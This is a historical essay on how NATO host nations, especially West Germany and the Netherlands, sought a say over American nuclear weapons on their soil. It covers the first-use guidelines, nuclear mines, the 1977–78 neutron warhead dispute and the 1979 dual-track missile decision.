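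While this dispute went on, West Germany gained a part in writing the rules. In October 1968 the Nuclear Planning Group asked Britain and West Germany to draft political guidelines for NATO's first use of nuclear weapons. The drafters disagreed over whether to address giving commanders advance authority to use the weapons, and whether to limit the weapons' explosive power and fallout according to where they would go off. NATO adopted the result in late 1969 as the Provisional Political Guidelines.

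These gave ministers and commanders criteria for judging when and how to start using nuclear weapons. Under them, a first strike was mainly a signal of NATO's resolve, meant to persuade the attacker to stop. Schmid notes in *Nukleares Skalpell oder Damoklesschwert?*, a German study of NATO's strategy debates, that the drafters deliberately left parts of the text vague. The final decision stayed with the country that owned the weapons. In August 1970 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of the 7,000 tactical weapons in Europe that "we have no rational doctrine for their use".

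Bonn sought promises from its other nuclear allies. From 1971 the British prime minister had to consult the chancellor directly before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in West Germany, but did not need the chancellor's agreement. France's Pluton missile, which entered service in 1974, had such a short range that its likely targets included places in West Germany. President François Mitterrand did not promise to consult Bonn about strikes there until February 1986, and the two governments had still not worked out how to do so when the Cold War ended.

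NATO's Nuclear Planning Group met at Gleneagles, Scotland, on 21 and 22 October 1986 (NATO 1986). Ministers there approved General Political Guidelines, the last of the period, to replace the provisional ones. The text is secret, but by most later accounts it moved the emphasis of a first strike away from the battlefield and towards the attacker's own territory, which would have met a long-standing German wish. Nothing public suggests that it gave any host nation a veto. A 1985 report to the US Senate had concluded that consultation was neither mandatory nor required by the chain of command.

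The Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, complained in 1986 that NATO's weapons and war plans favoured operational flexibility over political control, despite guidelines to the contrary. Many of the weapons still could not reach far beyond Germany, and this became the subject of the short-range missile dispute of 1987–1990.

### Nuclear mines

Nuclear mines, officially called atomic demolition munitions, made Bonn's problem most acute because NATO could use them only on its own territory. Papers Past's *'NUCLEAR LANDMINES' N.A.T.O. Studies Possibilities*, a New Zealand newspaper report of April 1968, explained that they were small nuclear charges for blocking mountain passes by blowing up hillsides, or for making a line of huge craters across an invader's path.

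A mine was useful only if, before the enemy arrived, the president had released it, engineers had taken it to the chosen road or pass and installed it, and NATO's own troops had withdrawn beyond it. Most of the planned sites were well forward, where an invasion would reach them early, so the president would have to release the mines at the start of a war or even before it.

Some allied governments and many commanders thought the mines were less likely than other nuclear weapons to cause escalation, since an explosion on NATO's own soil would be plainly defensive. They also wanted the U.S. president to give commanders some authority in advance, so that the mines would be ready in time. The United States refused to delegate authority to install or detonate the mines.

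By Rogers's account, the West Germans "noticeably cooled" on the mines once they had studied how much destruction these would cause in Germany. They saw that the supposed advantage of the mines, that they were purely defensive, guaranteed that the damage would fall on their own country. Using a few mines was also the kind of selective use on which Washington had promised in 1968 to consult Bonn, and the more seriously the two governments took that promise, the later the mines were likely to arrive.

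Soldiers drew the same conclusion. In June 1969 General Sir Desmond Fitzpatrick, who commanded the British army in West Germany, told a visiting British diplomat that nuclear mines were useless on his part of the front because he had no prospect of getting permission in time. Rogers had reported in January that, if the allies agreed on anything about the mines, it was that NATO could not count on early permission to use them and needed plans that worked without them.

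The mines nevertheless stayed in Europe until the mid-1980s, when the American general Bernard Rogers, then NATO's supreme commander, had them removed. By then a soldier could carry one on his back. Kem, an American army engineer, recalled the decision in an oral history and believed the main reason was fear that terrorists might steal them. He did not attribute their removal to Bonn. German doubts probably helped stop NATO from relying on the mines, but the American refusal to delegate authority mattered at least as much.

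### Did consultation change the plans?

Those who think consultation worked can point to the Nuclear Planning Group. Before it existed, most allied ministers knew little about the weapons in their countries. Within three years they had studied the likely damage, questioned the value of first use and lost confidence in nuclear mines, and West Germany was helping to draft NATO's guidelines. *When the world's at stake*, published in the online defence magazine *War on the Rocks*, similarly argues that NATO's history shows how much the United States and its allies can gain from confidential, high-level talks about nuclear weapons.

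Michaels reads the same history less favourably. He argues that NATO kept its procedure for deciding on nuclear use deliberately vague, because a clear one would have exposed a disagreement its members could not resolve. The vagueness preserved unity in peacetime but risked chaos in a war.

NATO's exercises support him. In a 1975 exercise, commanders sent warnings and then requests to use nuclear weapons, the allies discussed them, and the secretary general passed their views to the nuclear powers. But the messages travelled slowly. The West German ambassador complained that his country had fielded senior officials and others had not, which made the exercise a poor test. An American review of the 1977 exercise found that players tended to skip the difficult task of getting 15 nations to go to war together. No political leaders took part in Able Archer, the 1983 exercise that rehearsed the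 change from conventional to nuclear war.

Military plans could also differ widely from what ministers discussed. Fitzpatrick expected to need about 60 nuclear weapons around Bremen, Hanover and Paderborn alone in the first 30 hours of a war. He admitted the Germans would not like this. He also expected consultations to be so slow that commanders would have to request the weapons well before the situation became critical.

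West Germany's influence is least evident in the largest change of the period, NATO's move to flexible response. The United States had pushed for this strategy for years, and NATO could adopt it in 1967 because France, the main opponent, had left the integrated military command. The Europeans generally wanted to threaten nuclear use earlier than the Americans did. West Germany influenced the guidelines that followed, but these served an American strategy.

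The United States did not always consult its allies. In 1973 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to hold urgent talks if a nuclear conflict threatened, having shown the draft to Britain but not to all its NATO allies. The West German defence minister, Georg Leber, said that many German officials read the agreement as a duty to talk to the Soviet Union before using nuclear weapons, which would have undermined NATO's strategy. American officials had to assure the allies that the Athens Guidelines still applied.

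The two readings are partly about different things. Consultation affected which weapons the allies thought useful and what they wrote about first use. It did not settle who would decide in a war, which was where a host nation was most exposed. Lutsch, in *The Persistent Legacy*, a study of Germany's place in the nuclear order, describes West Germany's wish to help decide its own fate as an unsolvable problem that the allies managed by giving the country a voice but no control.

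### Credibility against consensus

Majnemer (2025) explains in *A Nuclear Veto?* that the problem is hard to solve because a real veto for the allies makes NATO's nuclear weapons less credible. The weapons deter an attack only if the attacker believes that NATO might use them. Each additional government that can block their use gives the attacker another reason to expect hesitation, and another government to threaten or split from the others.

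Without a veto, the host bears a risk it cannot control. The United States might launch a nuclear strike from the host's territory against the host's wishes, and the enemy might then retaliate against the host. The enemy might also strike first, to destroy the weapons before anyone used them. The host's opposition to nuclear use gives it little protection if the enemy knows the host cannot prevent that use.

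Majnemer's Cold War cases suggest that frightened allies care about more than the credibility of a promise to defend them. West Germany was among the most exposed members of NATO, and it repeatedly asked for assurances about consultation. She also cites research by Lauren Sukin in South Korea, another country under American nuclear protection. In some cases, South Koreans who had more faith in the American promise to use nuclear weapons for them were more likely to want their country to have its own. Sukin's explanation is that a believable promise also makes people fear a nuclear war that they did not choose.

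Host governments do not always want the responsibility that comes with a veto. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government worried that voters would press it to say no to nuclear use if they learned that Denmark could influence the decision. A government in that position may prefer an ambiguous right to consultation, which lets it tell voters it has a voice without saying how it would use it.

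### Who could stop nuclear use today

About 100 American nuclear bombs remain in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Desmaele (2025) argues in *Still a useful myth?* that they are still there mainly as tools for managing the alliance, partly because their presence obliges the allies to keep consulting each other.

The allies now have more formal say over the use of nuclear weapons than they had in the Cold War. NATO stated in a 2022 factsheet that a nuclear mission requires explicit approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The group works by consensus and includes every NATO member except France, so any member of the group could in theory block a NATO nuclear mission. But the United States owns the bombs and could act outside NATO. Some allies that don't host the bombs, such as Poland and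 the Czech Republic, would support a mission with refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences. If they refused, American forces could do much of this work themselves.

A host has more practical means of obstruction, and these depend on who would fly the aircraft.

| Base | Who would deliver the bombs | What the host could withhold | How the United States might get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
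| Ghedi (Italy), Büchel (Germany), Volkel (Netherlands) | Host crews in host aircraft | Crews, aircraft, runway and airspace | Keep the bombs from the host's crews and fly in its own aircraft, or move the bombs elsewhere |
| Aviano (Italy) | American crews from aircraft already at the base | Runway and airspace | Take off without permission |
| Incirlik (Turkey) | American crews, but with no aircraft permanently at the base | Entry for the aircraft, runway and airspace | Fly aircraft in without permission, or move the bombs elsewhere |

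If the 1962 consent agreement is still in force, Italy has the same written right over the bombs at both of its nuclear bases, Ghedi and Aviano. It could enforce a refusal at Ghedi, at least at first, by ordering its own pilots to stay on the ground, but at Aviano it would have to obstruct American aircraft on the runway or in the air. Majnemer doubts that any host would be willing or able to do that against a determined United States.

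Host crews also practise the mission. In a recent NATO nuclear exercise, Dutch F-35s from Volkel rehearsed carrying and releasing the bombs, according to *Rehearsing nuclear war*, an article on the website German Foreign Policy. Germany is buying 35 F-35s to replace its ageing Tornados in this role at Büchel, and the estimated cost of adapting the base has risen from 700 million to two billion euros. By paying for this, Germany also keeps the practical veto that comes with having its own crews and aircraft.

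Germany is no longer on the front line, as it was in the Cold War, and neither are the other hosts, so they have less reason to want early nuclear use and more reason to fear entrapment. Majnemer cites a survey taken after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which found that support for nuclear weapons had risen in Germany and the Netherlands. Most respondents in both countries still opposed using them, even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Poland and the Baltic states are closer to Russia and may worry more that a host would refuse to allow nuclear use.

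The rules for settling such a disagreement are no clearer than before, at least in public. Kamp (2025), an analyst of NATO's nuclear policy, points out that the alliance's last public review of that policy, from 2012, gives no criteria for using nuclear weapons or rules for consulting about their use. The allies must therefore trust the United States to keep any promises it has made them in private. Majnemer thinks that President Donald Trump has weakened this trust by threatening the sovereignty of Canada and Greenland and by making the defence of allies depend on their military spending.

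## The neutron warhead, 1977–1978

In the mid-1970s NATO still planned to stop a Soviet tank attack partly by firing nuclear shells and short-range missiles at targets inside West Germany. The United States hoped to do this with less destruction by using the enhanced-radiation warhead, which newspapers called the neutron bomb. It would kill tank crews mainly with radiation, and its blast would wreck a smaller area than that of the warheads already in Europe. The United States designed it for use in West Germany but never sent one there.

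### How the warhead worked

A hydrogen warhead starts with a small fission explosion, which splits heavy atoms and produces the heat and pressure needed to fuse light ones. Fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases about four-fifths of its energy as fast neutrons. In many hydrogen bombs a uranium casing absorbs these neutrons and adds to the explosion, but the designers of the enhanced-radiation warhead let them escape. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can pass through the steel that shields a tank crew from blast and heat, and they would kill the crew or make it too ill to fight.

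The explosion would still have flattened nearby buildings, but its lethal radiation would have reached further than the heavy blast damage. The weapon would also have left so little fallout that troops could have moved back into the area within hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017). However, Biddle reported in *Neutron Bomb* that some Pentagon officers said the weapon was not the "clean" device the public imagined.

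Samuel Cohen, a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out the idea for the neutron warhead in 1958, and the United States tested it successfully in 1962. The Pentagon saw little reason to pay for it until the 1970s, when officials began to doubt that the Soviet Union still believed NATO would use its battlefield nuclear weapons. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had far more tanks than NATO, and stopping them with the existing warheads would have destroyed many of the German towns that NATO was defending. In 1976 the Pentagon asked for an enhanced-radiation warhead for the Lance missile, which had a range of about 120 kilometres, and an enhanced-radiation shell for the army's eight-inch howitzer, which could fire just over 30 kilometres.

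### Less damage or a lower threshold

Supporters argued that a warhead that did less damage to towns was a more believable threat and so would make war less likely. General A.J.S. Wijting, the head of the Dutch defence staff, made this case to his new minister in January 1978, saying that tactical nuclear weapons could deter an attack only if they were ready for effective military use. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (Van Dijk, 2015), a history that draws on Dutch, German and American files, quotes his briefing.

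Opponents replied that leaders would be readier to use a weapon that did less damage. This would lower the nuclear threshold, the point in a war at which one side first uses nuclear weapons, and a small nuclear exchange might then grow into a large one. This argument appeared in several memoranda in the Dutch foreign and defence ministries in the summer of 1977. Pentagon officials told Dutch diplomats that the threshold would not change because only the president could authorise use. That was a weak answer, since the opponents were worried that a president would be readier to authorise the use of this weapon.

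Both sides believed the new warhead would be easier to use. They disagreed about whether this would frighten Soviet leaders more than it would tempt American leaders to use it, and no peacetime test could settle the question.

In public, critics made a simpler argument, that the weapon killed people and spared property. This was misleading, because the weapon also destroyed property, though less of it, but it was hard to counter. Robert McCloskey, then the American ambassador to the Netherlands, said in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories: "If you can turn that into any kind of public virtue, I defy you."

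### From a newspaper report to a demand on the allies

On 6 June 1977 the reporter Walter Pincus revealed in *The Washington Post* that the budget of the government's energy research agency contained money for a "neutron killer warhead". American newspapers had described such weapons since 1959, and Pentagon officials said they had discussed this warhead with the allies as many as four times in recent years without notable reaction. But President Jimmy Carter, in office for less than five months, knew nothing about it, and neither did his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, later said that without Pincus's articles the United States would have deployed the warheads and "nobody would have noticed".

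In West Germany the attack came from inside the governing party. Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat and architect of the country's reconciliation with Eastern Europe, published an article on 21 July asking whether humanity was going mad. He called the weapon "a symbol of the perversion of thought". The Humanistische Union's *Die Neutronenbombe* (1977), a comment by a German civil liberties group, called his indignation understandable but only partly relevant, because ever more fantastic weapons had raised the same question for years. Bahr nevertheless helped turn a technical matter into a moral one. A few days later Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Carter that the Europeans would accept the warhead if Washington pressed them, but "would breathe easier if you should cancel".

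Carter had his own reasons to hesitate. In his inaugural address he had called the elimination of nuclear weapons the ultimate goal, and Brzezinski recalled that Carter did not want the world to see him as an "ogre". The Senate had also required him to state that the warhead was in the national interest before the money could be spent. Because the United States would deploy the weapon in Europe for the allies' benefit, he could hardly state that if the allies did not want it. On 16 August the White House announced that he would consult them before deciding. In practice he wanted them to commit to deployment before he approved production.

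### The sole-host problem

West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, wanted the decisions taken in the opposite order. He told Brzezinski on 27 September that the United States should first decide alone whether to produce the warhead. NATO could then decide whether to deploy it, and the host countries should be named only after that. He also insisted that West Germany must not be the only host.

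This was the sole-host problem, a government's unwillingness to accept a weapon unless other allies accept it too. West Germany already hosted thousands of American nuclear weapons, but Schmidt did not want it to be the only country hosting the most notorious one. James Goodby, who worked on European affairs at the State Department, recalled that the Germans called what they were avoiding "singularity". Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the foreign minister, told Vance that the alliance had to stay united because Moscow was trying to divide Bonn and Washington.

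Schmidt also had a legal concern about production. In January 1978 he told the American ambassador, Walter Stoessel, that Washington was in effect asking the Europeans to decide whether to produce a nuclear weapon, which was especially awkward for West Germany because it had promised not to make nuclear weapons. Stoessel replied that production and deployment belonged together, since the warhead was useful only in Europe. Schmidt disagreed, pointing out that the United States had built nuclear mines and certain missiles without knowing whether Europe would take them. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* also records his promise that, if deployment became necessary, Carter "could rely on him".

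Schmidt's party wanted NATO to offer to give up the warhead in arms control talks with Moscow before West Germany accepted it. In return, the Soviet Union might withdraw some of its tanks or stop deploying the SS-20, a new missile that could reach all of Western Europe. The British defence secretary, Fred Mulley, doubted that Moscow would make concessions to stop a weapon that did not exist yet, which was an argument for letting Carter decide on production first.

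By the end of February 1978 each government's position depended on someone else's:

- The United States would produce the warhead if the allies, above all West Germany, said they were willing to deploy it.
- West Germany would deploy it if the United States first decided to produce it, if arms control talks then failed, and if at least one other ally deployed it too.
- Belgium, which Brzezinski considered one of the two most suitable hosts after West Germany, might reconsider if the talks failed but was not eager to accept it.
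- The Netherlands, his other candidate, was willing to use the warhead as a bargaining chip, but Dutch officials soon told the Germans that deployment on Dutch soil was out of the question.

Each condition was reasonable for the government that set it. Together they meant that Carter could not get the commitment he wanted from Schmidt until a second country agreed to host the warhead, and none did.

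### The resignation of the Dutch defence minister

The Netherlands had the strongest popular movement against the warhead. The Dutch Communist Party, which had lost five of its seven seats in the lower house in May 1977, launched a campaign called "Stop the Neutron Bomb" that August, with help from the Soviet Union and East Germany. The campaign eventually collected 1.2 million signatures in a country of about 14 million people. Dutch intelligence and the CIA knew about the communist role but judged that the opposition was genuine. In February 1978, the country's Protestant Council of Churches warned the cabinet that it would work to shape its members' consciences against the weapon.

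The Dutch government was badly placed to resist this pressure. Prime Minister Dries van Agt had taken office in December with a coalition of Christian Democrats and pro-business liberals. It held 77 of the 150 seats, but six Christian Democratic members had declared that they did not feel bound to support it. On 15 February opposition members proposed a resolution against the warhead. One of them was Bram Stemerdink, who had argued against acting without the allies when he was defence minister a few months earlier.

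His successor, Roelof Kruisinga, agreed with the resolution. He had spoken against the weapon before he joined the cabinet, and he wanted the government to object to it. The foreign minister, Chris van der Klaauw, would express only "great concern", and on 23 February most of the cabinet backed him. Later that day, Van der Klaauw stated the official position in parliament. Kruisinga then argued there against introducing the weapon and maintained that Van der Klaauw thought the same. Kruisinga resigned on 3 March, citing moral objections.

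Some of his former colleagues complained that his letter made him look like the only minister with a conscience. Van Dijk suspects that most of them also disliked the weapon. He suggests that they had discussed only procedure because a debate on the weapon's merits might have split the coalition or separated the Netherlands from its allies. Early on 8 March the lower house passed a resolution asking the government to tell NATO that a majority opposed production. The resolution was not binding, and the government still wanted to keep the warhead available for arms control talks.

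### The compromise of March 1978 and the deferral

American and West German officials meanwhile worked out a plan to get round the deadlock. It had three parts:

1. The United States would announce that it was going to produce the warhead.
2. It would offer not to deploy the warhead if the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20.
3. NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, would announce that the alliance supported this and was ready to deploy the warhead if the talks failed. Governments that disliked the plan, such as the Dutch, could say nothing.

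The plan avoided the sole-host problem by leaving the choice of hosts until after production had begun, so no government had to volunteer or publicly refuse. But it required the United States to act first, which Carter had been trying to avoid since August.

NATO's council was to meet on 20 March. Carter, who was in Georgia that weekend, reviewed what the allies were about to endorse and had the meeting cancelled. Goodby, who had helped draft the memorandum explaining the plan, thought Carter had not understood until the last moment how close NATO was to a decision. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, an American television programme of the time, gave a similar account, in which second-level officials had paired a firm American decision with a vague European commitment, and Carter saw in mid-March that he was about to commit the United States to production.

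Brzezinski, Vance and Brown warned Carter that a reversal would damage NATO. At the end of March he sent the deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, to tell the Germans that he was likely to decide against production. Schmidt said he could not hide his astonishment. Genscher flew to Washington, where on 4 April Carter asked him who would publicly commit to deployment and whether West Germany would do it alone. Genscher could only restate his government's conditions. Brzezinski told Genscher that he was avoiding the problem and that waiting for a second host would give the Russians a year for propaganda.

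Carter's advisers persuaded him to postpone production instead of cancelling it. On 7 April, in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) announced that he would decide later and that Soviet restraint in arms and deployments would influence his decision. Meanwhile, he ordered new warheads for the Lance missile and the eight-inch howitzer, designed so that the enhanced-radiation parts could be added later.

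### Who stopped the deployment?

Robert Hunter, who worked for Brzezinski, blamed the allies. In a 2005 oral history, he recalled that Carter asked Genscher whether Germany would deploy the warhead, and that Genscher answered, "Only if the Dutch will deploy it." Since the Dutch would not, Carter kept to his decision. Hunter concluded that the Germans had let Carter down and that Carter had accepted the blame for something that was not his fault.

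The official records of the 4 April meeting confirm that Genscher set a condition, though he claimed that the Dutch position was still open. But Hunter's account rests on his memory, and in another interview he named Belgium instead of the Netherlands. The timing is a bigger problem, because Carter had rejected the compromise more than two weeks before he met Genscher. Their conversation therefore cannot explain why Carter changed his mind in March, though it may explain why he did not change it again.

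George Vest, then an assistant secretary of state, remembered the German position differently. Carter's aide Stuart Eizenstat had told him that Carter abandoned the weapon because Brzezinski had warned that Bonn was about to back out, and Carter wanted to act first. Vest did not believe that the Germans had been about to withdraw. Christopher's account in *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom* supports him. On 31 March Schmidt asked which allies had reservations about production, and Christopher named the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Belgium. When Schmidt asked about Germany, Christopher said that Washington did not count it among them.

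Schmidt told Christopher that his government had fully agreed with the American plan before 20 March, including eventual deployment on German soil. In April he told parliament that Bonn had informed Washington six months earlier that it would accept the weapons, according to *Support for Carter* (1978), a news agency report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. That date looks too early. In late September 1977 he had told Brzezinski that his coalition would need two or three years to produce a majority for deployment, and the cabinet's security committee was still undecided in early October.

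The committee did reach a decision on 20 January 1978, and even Schmidt's opponents accepted this. In *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU*, a motion from the Christian Democratic opposition, Kohl and Zimmermann (1978) urged the government to follow the committee's decision and confirm to Carter that it was ready to deploy the weapon, including in West Germany. The government was therefore ready, but only if a second country also hosted the weapon, and nobody had found one. Both Schmidt and Carter could truthfully defend their positions, since Schmidt had kept his side of the plan but no country had promised to take the warhead unconditionally.

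The Dutch were less responsible than many people assumed at the time. A West German newspaper and the British journalist Christopher Hitchens, who disagreed about the weapon, both thought Dutch resistance had influenced Washington. Van Dijk calls the Dutch only the weakest link in a chain "full of weak links". He found no evidence that Carter ever gave Dutch reluctance as his main reason. An American official's handwritten notes from 20 March suggest that the Dutch and Danes had agreed to go along with the announcement and were dismayed when it fell through.

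Van Dijk gives more weight to the wider public aversion, which made every government reluctant to take responsibility. That aversion is well documented. In Europe it appeared in the petition and the party disputes, and in the United States polls moved from 44 per cent for and 37 per cent against in August 1977 to 47 per cent against in 1978. The effect of this aversion on Carter in March is harder to show. Van Dijk infers it from Carter's long search for political support, of which he never found enough, and adds that Carter began the search because he was reluctant himself.

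Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, treats Carter's ambivalence as the main explanation. He argues that the president came to doubt the warhead's military value because he feared that a limited nuclear war would grow into a general one, and decided that the political damage outweighed the benefits. Viola rejects both European resistance and moral scruple as causes. His evidence against moral scruple is good, since Carter would hardly have let work continue on a weapon he found uniquely immoral. Declassified files show that the United States made components for the warhead under Carter between 1978 and 1980, and in March 1980 Carter told a Bavarian politician that "we are still building the neutron bomb".

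Viola's evidence is less convincing against the first. In August 1978 Carter wrote to Brzezinski that he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapons "if Europeans will commit to accept them". This was the same condition as a year before, and it suggests that a firm offer from a second host might have changed his decision.

These explanations are more compatible than their proponents allow. Carter's doubts led him to demand a commitment in advance, and the allies' fear of public opinion kept them from giving one. The allies made deployment difficult and slow, but in March 1978 they agreed to a plan that would have allowed production, and Carter himself decided that month to stop it. Other cases also raise the question of how far such a mixed record counts as allied influence.

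### Production without deployment

President Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, separated the decisions on production and deployment, which Carter had tied together. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said in February that the United States would "very probably" want to deploy the weapon in Europe. The allies were wary after their experience with Carter and were already struggling to defend the planned deployment of longer-range missiles. In August Reagan announced that the United States would produce the warheads for Lance and the eight-inch howitzer and store them at home. This left the Europeans with no request to refuse, and Schmidt and Luns both endorsed the decision.

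Reagan's solution shows that the allies could keep the warhead off their territory, but could prevent its production only as long as an American president chose to make production depend on their agreement. Storing the warheads in the United States had a military disadvantage. In a crisis they would have had to cross the Atlantic before anyone could fire them, and a host government would have had another chance to object.

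The United States never sent the warheads to Europe. In September 1991, with a Soviet invasion no longer likely, President George H. W. Bush ordered the elimination of all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy dismantled the army's warheads over the following years and destroyed the last eight-inch shells in 2003. France, which had stayed out of the NATO dispute, began producing its own neutron weapon in 1982 and cancelled it in 1986.

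The damage to trust was immediate, though accounts from people who were there differ. Time's *More fallout from the nondecision on the neutron weapon* reported in April 1978 that relations between the United States and West Germany had fallen to their lowest point since the war. In his cable from the end of March, Christopher wrote that Schmidt took the news fairly calmly and was showing him souvenirs of America by the end of the meeting. Vest, who was also in the room, later said that he and Stoessel had told Christopher on the flight home that Schmidt was calm because the matter was too serious for anger, and that Schmidt no longer respected Carter as a leader.

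In public both governments played down the quarrel. Schmidt supported the deferral in parliament, then telephoned Carter to tell him that a resolution endorsing both their policies had passed with a majority of fifteen. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which paraphrases the call, Carter thanked him warmly and said it was time to put the issue behind them for a while. The British government told parliament that it also supported the deferral, according to Hansard (1978), the record of parliamentary debates.

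American diplomats thought the harm lasted. Schmidt had lost political support by backing an unpopular weapon at Washington's request, and had gained nothing. William Woessner, who dealt with Germany at the State Department, recalled in his ADST interview that it was a long time before any European leader took such a risk at home for the Americans again. According to Goodby, because of this experience officials told Carter that he had to make a clear decision on longer-range missiles for Europe, work it out with the allies and not go back on it. NATO agreed to deploy the missiles in December 1979.

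## Missiles for Western Europe, 1979–1990

NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and agreed that the United States would station 572 new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. They also backed an American offer to negotiate limits on such missiles with Moscow, so the agreement became known as the dual-track decision. Four of the five planned host countries received at least some of their missiles. The fifth, the Netherlands, put off accepting its share until November 1985 and never received any. West Germany took the new missiles, but in 1989 it obtained a delay in replacing the short-range Lance missile, and the United States cancelled the replacement a year later.

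### How the hosts shaped the plan

The ministers were responding mainly to the Soviet SS-20, which NATO (1979) described as more mobile and accurate than earlier missiles, with a longer range and several warheads. NATO had no land-based missile of comparable range in Europe. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had warned in October 1977 that the superpowers were about to limit their intercontinental weapons but not the SS-20, which threatened Western Europe but could not reach the United States. He feared that people would then doubt whether the United States would use its own nuclear forces to defend its allies, a danger strategists called decoupling.

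Declassified papers published by Burr (2009) in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* show that the Carter administration at first saw no need for new missiles and later accepted them for political and diplomatic reasons. British diplomats thought the West Germans had "overreacted", but they too wanted to avoid a crisis of confidence. Okamoto (2014), in *Britain, European Security and the Cold War, 1976–9*, notes that recent historians credit the European allies with more influence on the 1979 decision than earlier historians did. The allies used much of that influence to support deployment.

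In October 1978 West German officials also set a condition, telling the State Department that their country would accept no more ground-based nuclear weapons unless other NATO countries took some too. The same demand had helped to block the neutron warhead, and this time NATO planned for it. A committee of senior officials, the High Level Group, recommended "widespread basing" so that the allies would share the risk. Some analysts preferred to put cruise missiles on ships, where they would have been harder to destroy and needed no host country, but basing them at sea could not have shown that several governments were willing to run the same risk.

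The plan used two kinds of missile. The Pershing II, a ballistic missile, could travel 1,800 kilometres in 15 to 20 minutes. The ground-launched cruise missile, a small pilotless jet, flew low and much more slowly. *European NATO-Countries and the INF-Negotiations* (Zadra, 1989) lists how NATO divided the missiles among the host countries and what each host did.

| Host | Pershing II | Cruise missiles | Outcome |
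|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 | 96 | Deployment began in November 1983 |
| Britain | none | 160 | Deployment began in November 1983 |
| Italy | none | 112 | First missiles operational in March 1984 |
| Belgium | none | 48 | Accepted the first 16 in March 1985 and made the other 32 depend on arms talks |
| Netherlands | none | 48 | Accepted them in November 1985, but none arrived |

Late in the planning, Italy volunteered to host missiles. Belgium and the Netherlands expressed reservations in December 1979, so without Italy, West Germany might have been the only host on the continent.

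The offer to negotiate was also partly for the hosts' benefit. An American briefing paper of August 1978 observed that Bonn needed arms control as a "cover" for accepting the missiles. The British worried that negotiations would give governments an excuse not to go ahead. The ministers committed to deployment but said they would review how many missiles NATO needed in light of any results from the talks. They also promised to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe, so that the new missiles would not increase the total. This was a small concession, since the Pentagon had wanted to remove outdated warheads for years.

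NATO linked deployment to arms control talks, which made deployment easier to defend at home. The link also gave reluctant governments a respectable reason to wait, because they could always say that the talks needed more time.

### Six years of Dutch postponement

The Dutch government first tried to change the plan. In October 1979 the defence minister, Willem Scholten, argued that half the missiles would be enough for the time being. Carter answered at the end of the month that it was too late for such large changes. Under pressure from parliament, the Dutch then asked NATO to approve production but postpone the decision to deploy until it had seen the results of arms control. David Aaron, Carter's deputy national security adviser, called separating the two decisions "artificial and simply not feasible", because the White House could not ask Congress to pay for the missiles without a decision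 to deploy them.

If Prime Minister Dries van Agt had accepted the missiles unconditionally, enough Christian Democratic members of parliament would have deserted him to bring down his coalition. Polls suggested that a left-of-centre government more critical of NATO would replace it. According to the Wilson Center's *Explaining Dutch Reservations About NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision*, an introduction to the Dutch records, his solution was for the Netherlands to endorse the NATO decision and make a "commitment to commit", which meant deciding on its own 48 missiles two years later.

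Dries van Agt, the Dutch prime minister, spent the week before the Brussels meeting explaining the Dutch position to the leaders of Belgium, Italy, Britain, the United States and West Germany. He told Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that "a mass psychotic movement" was washing over his country. The Americans tolerated a delay in the Dutch decision but refused to let him combine it with further complaints about the size of the programme. Van Agt's weakness at home helped him, because pushing him harder might have produced a Dutch government that the allies liked less. The Dutch gained time, but NATO still approved all 572 missiles.

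When the two years ended in December 1981, American and Soviet negotiators had only just begun talks in Geneva, and the Dutch postponed the decision again. Ruud Lubbers, who became prime minister in 1982, was no keener to settle it. A British embassy telegram, excerpted in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKE The Hague telegram to FCO*, reported that he had "always been opposed to an unconditional yes". The embassy thought he was considering a conditional no and had yet to learn that this would not save his government either.

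On 1 June 1984 Lubbers's government announced that the Netherlands would accept the missiles if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s in place on 1 November 1985. The Soviet Union had already deployed 378 by June 1984, so Moscow could prevent Dutch acceptance only by stopping its programme at once. *Cruise Missiles and the Western Party System* (1986), an article on Dutch politics, interprets the formula as an attempt to secure eventual deployment while weakening opposition from the peace movement. The formula also let Lubbers blame Moscow for a decision that divided the Netherlands.

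Shortly before the deadline, the new Soviet general secretary, Mikhail Gorbachev, made an announcement that observers saw as an attempt to influence the Dutch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts*. The United States replied that the Soviet Union still had 441 SS-20s, despite its pledges to dismantle some. In October, campaigners gave Lubbers a petition against the missiles with about 3.7 million signatures, in a country of 14 million people.

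The Dutch cabinet accepted the missiles on 1 November. In a letter to parliament, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Approve Missile Deployment Plan*, Lubbers argued that more delay would make the Netherlands look unreliable and might lead Moscow to think it could still obtain a "unilateral Western reduction without negotiations". Yet his government postponed the missiles' arrival until 1988, the last year of NATO's schedule.

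*American Cruise Missiles Divide Europe* (2021), an article on the popular history website Never Was, offers a more dramatic explanation, in which Gorbachev sent Lubbers a message through the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, that he expected an arms deal the next year and that Lubbers should stall. The late arrival date fits this story, but a government that wanted to put off an unpopular event would have chosen the same date anyway. Lubbers also complained publicly that week that a letter from Gorbachev had disappointed him.

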